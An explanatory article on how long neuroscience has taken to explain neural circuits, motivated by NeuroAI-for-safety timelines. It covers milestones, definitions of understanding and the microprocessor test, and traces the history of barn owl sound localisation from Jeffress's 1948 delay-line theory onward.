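# How long neuroscience has taken to explain neural circuits

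## What a question about a neural circuit is, and how to time one

A neural circuit is a set of connected nerve cells, or neurons, that together do a particular job, such as moving the eyes to a target or keeping the stomach churning in rhythm. Neuroscientists usually start from something an animal does, then ask which cells produce it, how those cells connect and what they compute together. A circuit-level question is about how identified, connected neurons together produce a behaviour or a computation. Questions about how a single neuron fires, or whether damage to a brain region causes blindness, are not circuit-level questions.

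The word "circuit" is loosely defined. Wurtz (2015), in *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision*, defined a circuit as connected neurons "that are required to execute a given behaviour". He called this definition glib but thought it suited the state of knowledge, because researchers had worked out few of the brain's circuits in detail.

How long such work takes matters in practice because some researchers hope that neuroscience can inform AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) within about a decade. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses eight routes from brain research to safer AI. Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety, 3. Two subsystems* that people could plausibly reverse-engineer the brain's main systems within a decade or two,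 at least well enough to build brain-like AI, though he allows that it could take longer. Adam Marblestone, one of Mineault's co-authors, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his AI timelines were "in the 10-year-ish range", and that having the relevant brain maps by then would need "a really big push". He also complained that learning even basic facts about the brain through one-off experiments takes an incredibly long time. Plans like these make assumptions about how quickly researchers can answer questions about circuits, and the dates of past cases are one way to check those assumptions.

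### Cells, synapses and chemicals

A neuron takes in signals, mostly along branching fibres, and sends out its own along a single longer fibre, the axon. The usual signal is a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second. A neuron "fires" when it produces a spike. The axon ends at synapses, the contacts through which one neuron acts on another. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). At electrical synapses, current passes directly from cell to cell.

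Even these few parts can compute something. If two groups of neurons inhibit each other, the slightly more active group will tend to silence the other, so the pair in effect selects one of two options.

Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemical signals that change how neurons and synapses behave, so the same wiring can act in several ways. A circuit may respond differently in a hungry animal than in a fed one, even though its connections are the same. NIH's *BRAIN 2025* (2014), a working group's plan for the large American research programme called the BRAIN Initiative, adds that one neuron may take part in different circuits during different tasks.

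Neurons come in types, which differ in shape, chemistry, the genes they use and what they connect to. Types matter because a researcher who can pick out one type can record from it, or silence it, in animal after animal. The NIH group acknowledged that neuroscientists had no agreed definition of a type and proposed a provisional one based on properties that stay fixed. In 2014 a team at the Allen Institute in Seattle identified 49 types in the mouse's visual cortex alone. A decade later Bill Newsome, the Stanford neuroscientist who co-chaired the NIH group, said in an interview with Weiler, in *The BRAIN Initiative*, that researchers now knew every cell type in the mouse brain.

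A connectome is a map of every synaptic connection in all or part of a nervous system. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with just over 300 neurons, has had one since the 1980s. The adult fruit fly has 135,000 neurons and the human brain has 86 billion, according to Scientific American's *How to Map the Circuits That Define Us* (2017). Mammalian connectomes are still fragments. One large project analysed a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and a whole mouse brain is about 500 times that size, according to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*.

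### Recording, wiring and intervention

Evidence about circuits comes from measuring what neurons do, tracing how they connect, and interfering with them. Most of the delay in explaining circuits arose because none of these methods is enough on its own.

The classical recording tool is the electrode, a fine probe that picks up the spikes of a cell beside it. Newsome told Weiler that researchers used to record one cell at a time, and got through two or three hundred in a year. Calcium imaging uses a microscope and a camera to follow many cells at once. When a neuron fires, calcium enters it and makes a dye or an engineered protein light up, but the glow lags behind the spikes. Marta Zlatic, who studies fly larvae, told Scientific American that recording from all neurons was possible only about twice a second, and that she missed whatever happened in between.

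Besides speed, researchers are limited by what correlations can show. Suppose an animal has to decide whether it has seen more objects on its left or on its right, and a researcher finds neurons whose activity follows the running tally. Those neurons may compute the tally, or they may just as well receive it from somewhere else. *Neural circuit models for evidence accumulation through choice-selective sequences* points out that correlations between activity and behaviour cannot distinguish the two possibilities.

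The standard method for mapping wiring is electron microscopy. Technicians cut the tissue into very thin slices, photograph each slice, and trace every fibre from one image to the next. NIH's working group estimated that photographing takes ten times as long as cutting, and that tracing takes orders of magnitude longer still. One team spent more than 1,100 hours reconstructing a 160-neuron portion of the fruit fly's smell circuit. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation*, a study of the grid cells that help mammals keep track of their position, points out that a connection diagram does not settle whether the connections are strong enough to produce the observed activity. The diagram also does not settle whether the network generates a signal itself or only reshapes one that arrives from elsewhere.

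That leaves intervention. The oldest kind is the lesion, in which the experimenter destroys tissue to see what the animal no longer does. The results can be misleading. Wurtz recounts that he and a colleague, Mohler, removed part of the primary visual cortex in monkeys. The animals went blind in the corresponding part of the visual field but could see there again within a month. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, accounted for much of the recovery. When the experimenters damaged both structures, the blindness lasted throughout the 4 to 15 weeks of testing. Someone who had tested only monkeys with the cortical lesion, and only after a month, might have concluded that the cortex was not needed for seeing.

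Later methods act faster and do less damage. Injected drugs can silence a patch of brain for a day or so. Optogenetics gives chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, so that light can switch them on or off while the animal behaves.

Intervention also helps researchers work out how neurons are connected. Eve Marder recalls in *Understanding Brains* that in the early 1980s, after recording from three kinds of neuron in a lobster's stomach circuit, she and Judith Eisen realised that nine different circuits fitted the recordings equally well. They found the right one by using light to disable individual neurons or pairs of neurons, which was possible because the circuit had so few cells.

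### Five milestones

The NIH group wrote that understanding a circuit means characterising its cells, defining their synapses, watching their activity during behaviour, perturbing that activity, and working out its algorithm. Newsome's list of what held the field back in 2013 is nearly the same: no full parts list, no full circuit diagram, weak tools for measuring and changing signals, and the need for a theory. The items on both lists are easy to turn into events with dates.

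1. *Question posed.* Someone publishes the question in a form that an experiment on neurons could answer.
2. *Cells identified.* Researchers pick out the particular neurons involved, by their position, activity, shape or genes.
3. *Wiring established.* Researchers show how those neurons connect to one another, including which connections excite and which inhibit.
4. *Causal test passed.* An experimenter switches chosen neurons on or off, and the behaviour changes as the theory says it should.
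5. *Computation explained.* A model built from the known cells and connections predicts the results of new experiments correctly.

Recording has no milestone of its own because it contributes to several, especially finding the cells and checking the model. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the fifth milestone amounts to understanding, but a reader can at least look up whether it has been reached.

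Scientific American describes a study of fly larvae that illustrates the milestones. A larva that feels a puff of air may scrunch its head in one time and bend it away the next. Zlatic, Albert Cardona and their teams traced the circuit, used light to activate the neurons they suspected, and watched the circuit for scrunching become inhibited, within milliseconds, as the one for bending grew stronger. They then built a computational model that predicts how a larva will respond to a given stimulus. The project thus combined wiring, intervention and a model. Whether it reached the fifth milestone depends on whether the model went on to predict the results of experiments not used to build it. A model of the whole adult fly brain has partly met that kind of standard. According to *Connectomes*, a recent review, researchers tested its predictions by silencing and light-activating neurons in living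 flies, and the predictions held up.

The milestones are numbered for convenience. Wurtz describes a progression from anatomy to recording to perturbation, but adds that work on a circuit goes through it "rarely in such a neat order". People can argue for decades about what a circuit does after its wiring diagram is finished. A theory can also come before anyone has found the cells involved. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, two computer scientists, worked out a learning rule driven by the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) recounts that they did so independently of Wolfram Schultz, who discovered that dopamine neurons in the midbrain carry such a signal. An early theory like this reaches the fifth milestone only after somebody has tied it to actual cells and connections and it has survived new experiments.

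### Starting and stopping the clock

A duration means little without the two milestones it runs between. The date of each milestone is the year of the first publication that reached it with a result that has held up, even if other laboratories later refined that result. In the nineteenth century, for example, Ferrier, working in England, reported that the primary visual cortex was in the parietal lobe, towards the top of the brain. Munk, in Berlin, correctly placed it in the occipital lobe, at the back, so the date for locating the primary visual cortex is the year of Munk's publication.

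An invented case shows how much the choice of milestones can matter. A beetle drops off its leaf when a bird's shadow passes over but stays put under a cloud's shadow.

| Year | What happens | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | A zoologist asks in print how the beetle's brain tells the two shadows apart | Question posed |
| 1985 | Electrode recordings turn up two brain cells that fire only for fast shadows | Cells identified |
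| 1990 | Electron microscopy shows what the two cells connect to | Wiring established |
| 1993 | A laboratory kills the two cells with a laser, and the beetles stop dropping | Causal test passed |
| 2000 | A model of the circuit correctly predicts how beetles react to shadows nobody had tried | Computation explained |

In the beetle, the causal test came 8 years after researchers found the cells, and the explanation of the computation came 15 years after. That explanation came 30 years after the zoologist's question. All three figures are correct, so a writer could make neuroscience look quick or slow by choosing among them. The 15-year figure is the natural answer to "how long between identifying a circuit and understanding it", but it leaves out the 15 years spent finding the cells. Anyone planning a similar project has to allow for those years too, unless the cells have already been found.

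Medical researchers have had this problem too. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers on how long health research takes to become treatment and found few of them comparable, because they measured different things at different points. Agreement between studies can also be misleading. *How long does biomedical research take?* notes that three studies each found a lag of 17 years but measured different, if overlapping, stretches of the process.

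Some questions have no finishing date. If nobody had built the beetle model, for example, the case would stand in 2026 at 56 years since the question and 41 since the discovery of the cells, and both numbers would be minimums. Statisticians call such a case censored. Leaving censored cases out makes the average time too short, because the slowest questions are the most likely to be unfinished.

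## What counts as understanding a circuit

Neuroscientists disagree about when a circuit counts as understood. Some accept a convincing account of the procedure it follows, some accept a successful causal test, and others would wait until someone can repair the circuit or build another. The date at which a circuit counts as understood can differ by decades depending on the standard used.

### Levels and mechanisms

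David Marr, who studied vision, set out the best-known standard in 1982. He distinguished three levels for describing a brain. The computational level is the problem the brain has to solve, the algorithmic level is the procedure it follows, and the implementational level is the physical machinery that carries out the procedure.

An animal that has to decide whether it has seen more objects on its left or on its right faces the problem of finding the larger number. It could count each side and compare the totals, or it could keep a running difference, adding one for each object on the left and subtracting one for each on the right. Both procedures give the same answer, so the animal's choices alone may not show which one it uses. Many different arrangements of neurons could carry out either procedure.

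Anyone who wants all three levels has to wait for the fifth milestone, computation explained. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that circuit studies usually aim for less than this, something like the algorithmic level, which is a simplified story about how the system transforms information. One example she gives is that successive visual areas gradually "untangle" the activity that different objects evoke, until the brain can distinguish the objects whatever the viewing angle. Researchers can derive predictions from this idea, although it is not a quantitative model. It also doesn't depend on a wiring diagram, so someone satisfied with it could consider the circuit understood before the third milestone.

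Whittington and Dorrell (2026) make a respectable case for stopping there in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*. They distinguish biological details that limit which procedures a brain can use from details that only keep the brain working. In a computer, a small memory rules out some programs, while the chemistry of the silicon is vital but doesn't restrict the choice of program. They suspect that few biological details limit the brain's procedures, and point to successful models of the cerebellum and of the fly's sense of direction that leave out almost all the biology. They admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", and note that in vision, researchers often cannot say what the task is, let alone the procedure.

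In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), Ehud Ahissar of the Weizmann Institute objects that Marr's followers treat brains as machines for solving known tasks. He argues that brains evolved by surviving and that nobody gave them a task to solve.

By the 2000s, Carl Craver and other philosophers of science were defending a standard closer to laboratory practice. For these mechanists, explaining what a system does means describing its parts, how they are organised, and what happens when someone intervenes on them. These requirements nearly match the second, third and fourth milestones. A mechanist could therefore consider a circuit explained after the causal test, provided that the cells and wiring were already known. For the invented beetle that drops when a bird's shadow passes, that would be 1993, when the laboratory killed the two cells. Zoologists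 would then know that the beetle needs those cells and what they connect to, but perhaps not how they tell a fast shadow from a slow one. A stricter mechanist would count how they do this as part of the mechanism and wait for the model in 2000.

Craver himself warned against stopping too soon, in a line Lindsay quotes, because "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". Lindsay suggests turning each insight into a prediction and running an experiment that would show if it is wrong. The fifth milestone includes the same precaution.

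### Repairing a radio, building a brain

Lazebnik (2002), a biologist who worked on cell death, proposed repair as the test of understanding. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, he imagined his colleagues trying to mend an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They would raise money to buy many identical working radios and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios at close range with metal particles, to see what stopped the music. One laboratory would find that a long metal object was essential and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find a graphite object that some radios needed instead. The two camps would quarrel until somebody discovered a switch that determined which object mattered.

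The biologists trying to fix Lazebnik's radio would eventually have a list of every part, every connection and the effect of every removal. They could then replace a burnt-out component, but they would probably be stuck if several components were slightly out of tune, because bad tuning doesn't change how a part looks or what it connects to. An engineer could fix the radio, and Lazebnik thought this was because engineers have a better language for describing it. Their diagrams follow fixed rules and give each component's value, while biologists' diagrams mostly show arrows between the proteins they favour. He answered the objection that cells are too complex for engineering methods by saying that an approach that does badly on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one.

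Lazebnik was writing about molecules inside cells, but the same problem applies to neurons, where the tuning includes synaptic strengths. A researcher can replace a burnt-out part soon after the second milestone. Retuning requires knowing quantitatively how all the parts produce the output together, so a circuit judged by a demanding repair test counts as understood only at the fifth milestone or later.

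Building a working copy seems a harder test still. Ahissar cites the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he did not understand what he could not create. Cashin-Garbutt (2022), in *What does it mean to understand the brain?*, collected the views of nine neuroscientists, one of whom, Joe Paton, called building a brain the "litmus test" of understanding it. Paton would not insist on an exact replica, since a builder might leave out much of the biology and still reproduce a good deal of the behaviour. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, put a version of this into practice by building a vision model on principles taken from the visual cortex and testing it on the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. In their view, a principle borrowed from the brain must be shown to work in a model that solves real problems.

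If the test of understanding a circuit is building a copy, the time needed depends on what the copy has to match. If it only has to match behaviour, an engineer might succeed before anyone has found the cells. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's collection, Dileep George says the builders should also be able to map their system onto the brain's microcircuits in detail, which brings the test back to the fifth milestone. An exact replica would take longer still and might explain less. Zahid Padamsey told Cashin-Garbutt that a supercomputer simulating every atom of a brain should reproduce its activity, yet "we wouldn't understand anything", because the model would have far too many parameters. For him, understanding means predicting as much as possible from as few parameters as possible.

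### The microprocessor test

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used an existing simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. An earlier team had dissolved the chip's casing in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation could run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and it gave the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three behaviours, simulated ten seconds of each, and analysed the chip as they would a brain.

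They also knew what a good answer looks like, because computer science students learn it. The chip reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder translates it into signals that switch other parts on and off. An arithmetic unit then works on numbers held in small stores called registers. Each of these units consists of simpler circuits made of transistors. Any method that helped researchers understand the chip ought to have brought them closer to this description.

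"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" began with lesions, jamming each transistor in turn in the "on" position and checking whether each of three games still drew its first frame. Jamming made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for another 1,560, and stopped only one game for 186. Those 186 perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need during the seconds simulated, so it would be wrong to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. The table gives the other analyses.

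| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections, as one sorts neurons into types | Several apparent types, including one that stores digital states | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Relating single transistors to brightness on the screen | Some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct connection with that brightness |
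| Measuring correlations among 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs but strong coordination overall, as in brains | The chip produces this pattern through very simple interactions |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Brain-like rhythms that differ by region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Inferring which regions influence which from the timing of their activity | The registers affect the accumulator, where results collect | In Pitfall, the accumulator's effect on the registers; in Donkey Kong, a false link between two parts of the decoder |
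| Reducing all the activity to six components | The chip's clock, and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes an instruction |

Several results were true, and some would have looked publishable if they had come from a brain, but together they did not explain the chip the way a textbook does. More data of the same kind could hardly have helped, because the researchers already had all of it. Jonas and Kording thought it would have helped to have control over exactly what the chip was computing during each lesion, methods that look for hierarchies, and better theory. With better theory, someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

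The test counts against the copy standard because Jonas and Kording started with a perfect working copy of the chip and still had to explain how it worked. It also shows why the fourth milestone requires behaviour to change *as the theory predicts*. They intervened on every transistor in the chip but had no theory to test. Copying a nervous system is harder because a transistor's response to its inputs is fixed and known, while a neuron's usually is not. This has hampered attempts to simulate the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring diagram.

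### Whether a brain is like a chip

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience said they had had the same idea years before, and others said he was attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute made the critics' case in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, arguing that a few people designed the 6502 chip to an exact specification, whereas the brain became highly specialised over millions of years of evolution. The brain also has spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and it rewires itself as it learns, so its software cannot be separated from its hardware. He concluded that methods suited to the chip need not work on the brain, or the reverse.

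Some of these differences don't help the critics. Spare circuits and rewiring make lesions harder to interpret, and Jonas and Kording had argued that the chip should be easier to study because it is smaller, fully predictable and open to any experiment. The specialisation matters more. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog post, argues that a single transistor's activity has little to do with what is on the screen because chip designers deliberately keep the levels of a computer independent, so that any program can run on the hardware. Brains develop and learn by gradually adjusting the whole system, which ties the activity of particular cells more closely to the outside world. For example, researchers have found neurons that respond to one celebrity, and have used recordings to predict where an animal will go next.

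That is a fair reason to expect more from recording in a brain than in a chip, but the results could still be misinterpreted. Lindsay recommends artificial neural networks as a better test bed because, like brains, they acquire their abilities by gradual adjustment, and experimenters can observe and alter every part of them. Studies of these networks have already undermined the popular assumption that units which respond selectively to something are especially important for dealing with it, since strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

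Another way to answer the challenge is to reverse-engineer a real circuit successfully. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* examines the circuit that tracks a fruit fly's heading, which has fewer than a hundred neurons. The study derived the circuit's effective layout, then used a computer search to find synaptic strengths that would make it work as a ring attractor, a loop of cells that holds a heading as activity at one place on the ring. Because the strengths came from a search and not from measurement, the result shows that the layout can work this way, but not that the fly's own synapses have those strengths. Success with one circuit also may not carry over to others. George and colleagues warn that evolution tends to produce idiosyncratic circuits, so taking one apart may reveal little more than a clever solution to one animal's problem.

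### Behaviour first

In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues complained that powerful new tools had encouraged researchers to study neurons without first analysing behaviour closely. Switching cells on and off can show that they are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, but not what processes make up that behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues thought careful analysis of tasks and behaviour was a better way to discover those processes, and that it should usually come before the work on neurons. Researchers could then use interventions to test whether particular cells carry out the processes.

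The chip supports them up to a point, since the lesions were uninformative largely because each game involved so many operations at once. There was also precedent in neuroethology, the study of the neural basis of natural behaviour, which had long focused on behaviours essential to an animal's survival, according to *Allocating structure to function*. Whittington and Dorrell agree that analysing behaviour is critical but argue that it isn't enough, because too many procedures can produce the same behaviour, as with the two ways of counting objects.

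Accepting the argument would change both the start and end points for measuring how long an explanation takes. If nobody has yet broken a behaviour into its parts, a question about it may not be ready for an experiment on neurons, so the first milestone would come later. The end point could also change, because a good behavioural analysis might supply the procedure before anyone has found a single cell.

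### Present opinion

A few researchers would rather not use the word. Florian Engert, who maps the zebrafish brain at Harvard, told Scientific American that he tries to avoid "understand", and that someone who has mapped a thing out has not really understood anything. Ben Hayden of the University of Minnesota told Cashin-Garbutt that he cares about reducing the burden of addiction, depression and anxiety, and that if researchers do this, it hardly matters whether they understand the brain. By his standard, the wait would end with a successful treatment, which could come before or after any of the five milestones. Lindsay describes a third position, whose supporters doubt that a compact account of the brain's computations exists and would have neuroscientists describe the brain's architecture, the goals it learns to meet and its learning rules instead. Lindsay herself thinks it reasonable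 to expect some description shorter than a list of every connection and activity value.

In 2025 the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a neuroscience institute in London, asked 12 researchers whether we will ever truly understand the brain. It put three replies under "never", two under "not in our lifetime", two under "it depends on the definition", three under "is it even possible?" and two under "eventually". Opinion was less divided than these headings suggest. Ahissar, whose reply was under "eventually", thought full understanding was unattainable and expected only a gradual gain in practical understanding. Peter Dayan of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics put the chance of complete understanding at essentially zero, but hoped that neuroscientists would know enough in the medium term to help with predictions and treatments in psychiatry.

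Twelve people chosen by one institute are not a representative sample of the field. The question was about whole brains, but two replies also apply to circuits. Botond Roska, who answered "never" for the brain, thought researchers might one day understand what circuits do, down to the single cell. Arjun Bharioke, who works at the same institute in Basel, would not accept a replica as proof of understanding. He would be content if he could look at a group of neurons and their connections and correctly guess what one of the neurons would do. He said there are currently not even general rules for making such a guess.

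### The effect on the dates

Bharioke's test is close to the fifth milestone, and in real circuits the gap between it and a weaker standard can be wider than it was for the beetle. The crab's stomach circuit has 30 neurons, and its wiring diagram had existed for decades when Eve Marder told Scientific American in 2017 about the puzzles the circuit still posed. Allen Selverston, who also studied such circuits, had asked in print whether they were understandable at all. The case was finished long ago if understanding a circuit only means knowing its wiring, but it is still censored if understanding also requires knowing how the circuit keeps working while its molecular components are replaced.

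## How the barn owl locates sounds, 1948 onward

A barn owl can find a mouse in total darkness by listening for it. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress, a psychologist at the University of Texas who studied hearing, published a theory that explains much of how the owl does this, in a paper titled *A Place Theory of Sound Localization*. He was not thinking about owls, and the relevant cells in the owl's brain were discovered 30 years later.

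Researchers already knew which cues listeners use. In 1907 the physicist Lord Rayleigh had pointed out that a sound from one side reaches the nearer ear first, and is also louder there because the head blocks some of it on the way to the other ear. This did not explain how neurons could measure a difference in arrival time far shorter than a single spike. In his article, Jeffress posed that question, which is the first milestone, and proposed an arrangement of neurons that would measure the difference.

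### Jeffress's row of cells

A simple model of the circuit is a row of neurons running from left to right. A fibre from the left ear enters at the left end and contacts each neuron in turn, and a fibre from the right ear does the same from the right end. Spikes take time to travel, so a neuron near the left end receives the left ear's signal early and the right ear's signal late. Each neuron is a coincidence detector, meaning that it fires most strongly when the two signals arrive together.

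If a sound comes from straight ahead, the signals from the two ears start at the same moment and meet at the middle neuron. If it comes from the right, the right ear's signal starts first and has already passed the middle when it meets the left ear's signal, so the neuron that fires most is nearer the left end. This kind of scheme is called a place code because the position of the most active neuron represents the direction of the sound. The rest of the brain only has to register which neuron is active, without measuring any times.

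Mathematically, the row performs a cross-correlation. Take the signal at the left ear, L, and the signal at the right ear, R, shift R by a delay τ, multiply the two at every moment t, and add up the products:

C(τ) = Σ L(t) × R(t − τ)

If a sound reaches the left ear 300 microseconds (millionths of a second) after the right ear, the sum is largest when τ is 300 microseconds. Each neuron tests one value of τ, so the whole row tests them all at once.

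The scheme needs neurons that fire at very precise times. Carr and MacLeod (2010) note in *Microseconds Matter* that animals detect time differences of tens of microseconds. They can do this even though spikes last much longer, because only the start time of each spike matters. Fibres in the auditory nerve tend to fire at a particular point in each cycle of the sound wave, which is called phase locking, so their spikes record fairly exactly when the wave arrived.

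### From an angle to a length of fibre

Suppose the ears are 21.5 centimetres apart, as in a person, and a sound comes from 30° to the right. If we treat its path as a straight line, the sound travels an extra 21.5 × sin 30°, or 10.75 centimetres, to reach the left ear, which takes 313 microseconds at 343 metres per second. For the two ears' signals to arrive at a neuron at the same time, the right ear's signal must take 313 microseconds longer to get there than the left ear's.

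The extra length of fibre needed depends on how fast the spikes travel. Fibres without an insulating sheath conduct at roughly 0.5 to 10 metres per second, and insulated ones can be much faster. At an assumed 5 metres per second, a spike covers about 1.6 millimetres in 313 microseconds, so the path from the right ear to that neuron must be that much longer than the path from the left. The table repeats the calculation for other angles.

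| Angle from straight ahead | Extra distance to the far ear | Time difference | Extra fibre at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 cm | 0 µs | 0 mm |
| 2° | 0.75 cm | 22 µs | 0.11 mm |
| 30° | 10.75 cm | 313 µs | 1.6 mm |
| 75° | 20.8 cm | 605 µs | 3.0 mm |
| 90° | 21.5 cm | 627 µs | 3.1 mm |

These lengths would fit easily inside a brainstem, so the proposal was at least physically possible. The table also shows why listeners are worse at locating sounds to the side. Moving a sound from 0° to 2° changes the time difference by 22 microseconds, and moving it from 75° to 90° changes it by about the same amount. People are accurate to a degree or two in front of them but only to about 15° at the side. This doesn't support Jeffress's proposal, though, because any circuit that relied on the time difference would have the same weakness.

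Smaller heads make sounds harder to locate by timing because the differences in arrival time between the ears are smaller. Carr and MacLeod put the useful range of time differences at about 600 microseconds for humans and 150 for gerbils. At the same assumed speed, a gerbil's longest delay would need only 0.75 millimetres of extra fibre, and the steps in length between neighbouring directions would be proportionally smaller. Barn owls can separate sounds about 2° apart, as humans can, even though their time differences change by fewer microseconds per degree.

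### The map in the midbrain

The barn owl was a good animal to study because its behaviour depends heavily on hearing. Roger Payne showed in the 1960s that owls find mice by the sounds the mice make, not by heat or smell. The barn owl's ears are lopsided, so a sound from below is louder in the left ear and a sound from above is louder in the right. The owl can therefore use the difference in a sound's arrival time at the two ears to judge its horizontal angle, and the difference in loudness mainly to judge its elevation. Owls with symmetrical ears, such as the great horned owl, could not be trained to find prey in the dark.

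Masakazu Konishi began working on barn owls at Princeton, after a local birdwatcher supplied him with three nestlings. He moved to the California Institute of Technology in 1975, and Eric Knudsen joined him there the following year. They moved a loudspeaker along a track around the owl's head, played sounds from many positions, and recorded from neurons in part of the midbrain now called the inferior colliculus. In 1978 they reported that each neuron responded to sounds from one region of space. The neurons were also arranged by the direction they preferred, with horizontal angle changing steadily along one axis of the tissue and elevation along another.

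A map like this is more surprising in hearing than in touch or vision. Neighbouring points on the skin or the retina correspond to neighbouring places on the body or in the scene, so the brain can get a map by keeping the fibres in order. The inner ear sorts sounds by pitch rather than by location, so the owl's brain has to work out the map by comparing the signals from the two ears.

The second milestone, cells identified, is best dated to the 1978 paper, 30 years after Jeffress's article. The paper did not show that Jeffress was right, because the neurons in the map could have received their information about direction from a circuit of quite different design. His theory also did not cover elevation. To test the theory, researchers had to look closer to the ears, at the place where signals from the two sides first meet.

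### Finding the delay lines

Working back from the map, neuroscientists found that the owl's brain processes the two cues in separate pathways. Each fibre of the auditory nerve carries information about both timing and loudness, and connects to two groups of cells. Neurons in the nucleus magnocellularis fire at a consistent phase of the sound wave (phase-locking) and are fairly insensitive to loudness, while those in the nucleus angularis respond to loudness but phase-lock poorly.

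The timing pathway first combines signals from both ears in the nucleus laminaris, where the anatomy resembles Jeffress's row. Incoming fibres act as delay lines, converting distance travelled into time, and the neurons fire most strongly when phase-locked spikes from the left and right coincide. This arrangement produces an orderly map of time differences. In the loudness pathway, one ear excites the neurons and the other inhibits them, so their firing rate reflects the difference in loudness between the ears. The pathways come together in the inferior colliculus, where a neuron in Knudsen and Konishi's map responds only if the time and loudness differences both match its own patch of space.

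By 1998, when Philip Joris and colleagues reviewed the evidence, anatomy and recordings had largely confirmed the basic premises of Jeffress's model, arguably more closely in birds than in mammals. The third milestone, establishing the wiring, was therefore reached between 1978 and 1998.

The fifth milestone, computation explained, can reasonably be placed in the same period. Jeffress's theory was already decades old and had predicted features that nobody had yet seen in an owl. Only the later model meets the milestone, because it combines Jeffress's row with the loudness pathway and accounts for the selectivity of the neurons in the map. The explanation therefore came at most 50 years after the question was posed and at most 20 years after the cells were discovered.

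### From the map to the head turn

An owl turns its head towards a sound. The optic tectum, the part of a bird's midbrain that corresponds to the superior colliculus in mammals, helps direct the movement. In 1989 Knudsen, John Olsen and Steven Esterly reported that neurons' preferred time difference varied mainly along the tectum's horizontal axis, and their preferred loudness difference mainly along its vertical axis. The match with actual directions was imperfect, partly because the loudness difference also depends somewhat on the sound's horizontal angle.

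Knudsen also inactivated the tectum and found that the owls' orienting to sounds changed. This meets the fourth milestone, the causal test, only loosely, because it shows that normal orienting depends on the tectum, which would be true under many theories of how the owl measures direction. A much sharper test would use the map: silence the neurons at one spot and see whether the owl misjudges sounds from the matching direction but still locates the others. Testing Jeffress's idea would require altering the delays, earlier in the pathway.

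Prism experiments gave a different kind of evidence that the map matters to behaviour. Knudsen and his colleagues fitted owls with prisms that shifted their view to one side. The auditory map shifted to match, and the owls began to misplace sounds, although their ears were normal. Young owls adjusted most, but adults could adjust too, particularly if they had experienced similar distortions when young.

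Work by Brainard and Knudsen in 1993 located at least some of this adjustment in the inferior colliculus, at a stage after the time difference has been measured. The adjustment could therefore fit Jeffress's theory, in which direction depends on the length of fibres. The delay lines could stay as they were while the owl learned which new direction each time difference indicated for its own head.

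### A different answer in mammals

Jeffress studied human hearing, so the obvious next step was to look for his row of cells in mammals. The mammalian counterpart of the owl's nucleus laminaris is the medial superior olive, a group of neurons in the brainstem. *Cellular and synaptic specializations for sub-millisecond precision in the mammalian auditory brainstem*, a review, reports general agreement that these neurons are coincidence detectors, as Jeffress proposed, but active debate about where the internal delays come from and what inhibition contributes. Experiments published by Tom Franken and colleagues in 2015 suggested that the neurons' own electrical properties produce some of the delay, which would mean that fibre length does not explain all of it.

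According to Encke and Hemmert (2018), in *Extraction of Inter-Aural Time Differences Using a Spiking Neuron Network Model*, recordings at several stages of the mammalian auditory pathway suggest that the brainstem does not use a place code. They describe an alternative in which the brain compares the overall activity of the left and right olives. As an invented example, a sound straight ahead might produce 50 spikes on each side, while one from the right produces 70 on the left and 30 on the right. The brain could work out the direction from the difference, regardless of which neurons fired.

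The main reason to doubt the place code is that many of the neurons respond best to a time difference larger than the animal's head can produce, as Sierksma and Borst (2024) explain in *Developmental fine-tuning of medial superior olive neurons*. In Jeffress's row, such a neuron would stand for a direction from which no sound can come. If the brain instead compares the two sides, the neuron is useful, because its firing can rise steadily as a sound moves across the whole range of possible directions. Sierksma and Borst recorded from gerbils and found that these best time differences were even larger soon after the animals began to hear, then shrank over the following weeks.

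Whether this refutes Jeffress depends on which part of his theory one considers essential. Someone who cares mostly about the computation can say that mammals still delay signals and detect coincidences, as he proposed. But he called it a place theory, and it is doubtful that mammals encode a sound's direction by which neurons respond most.

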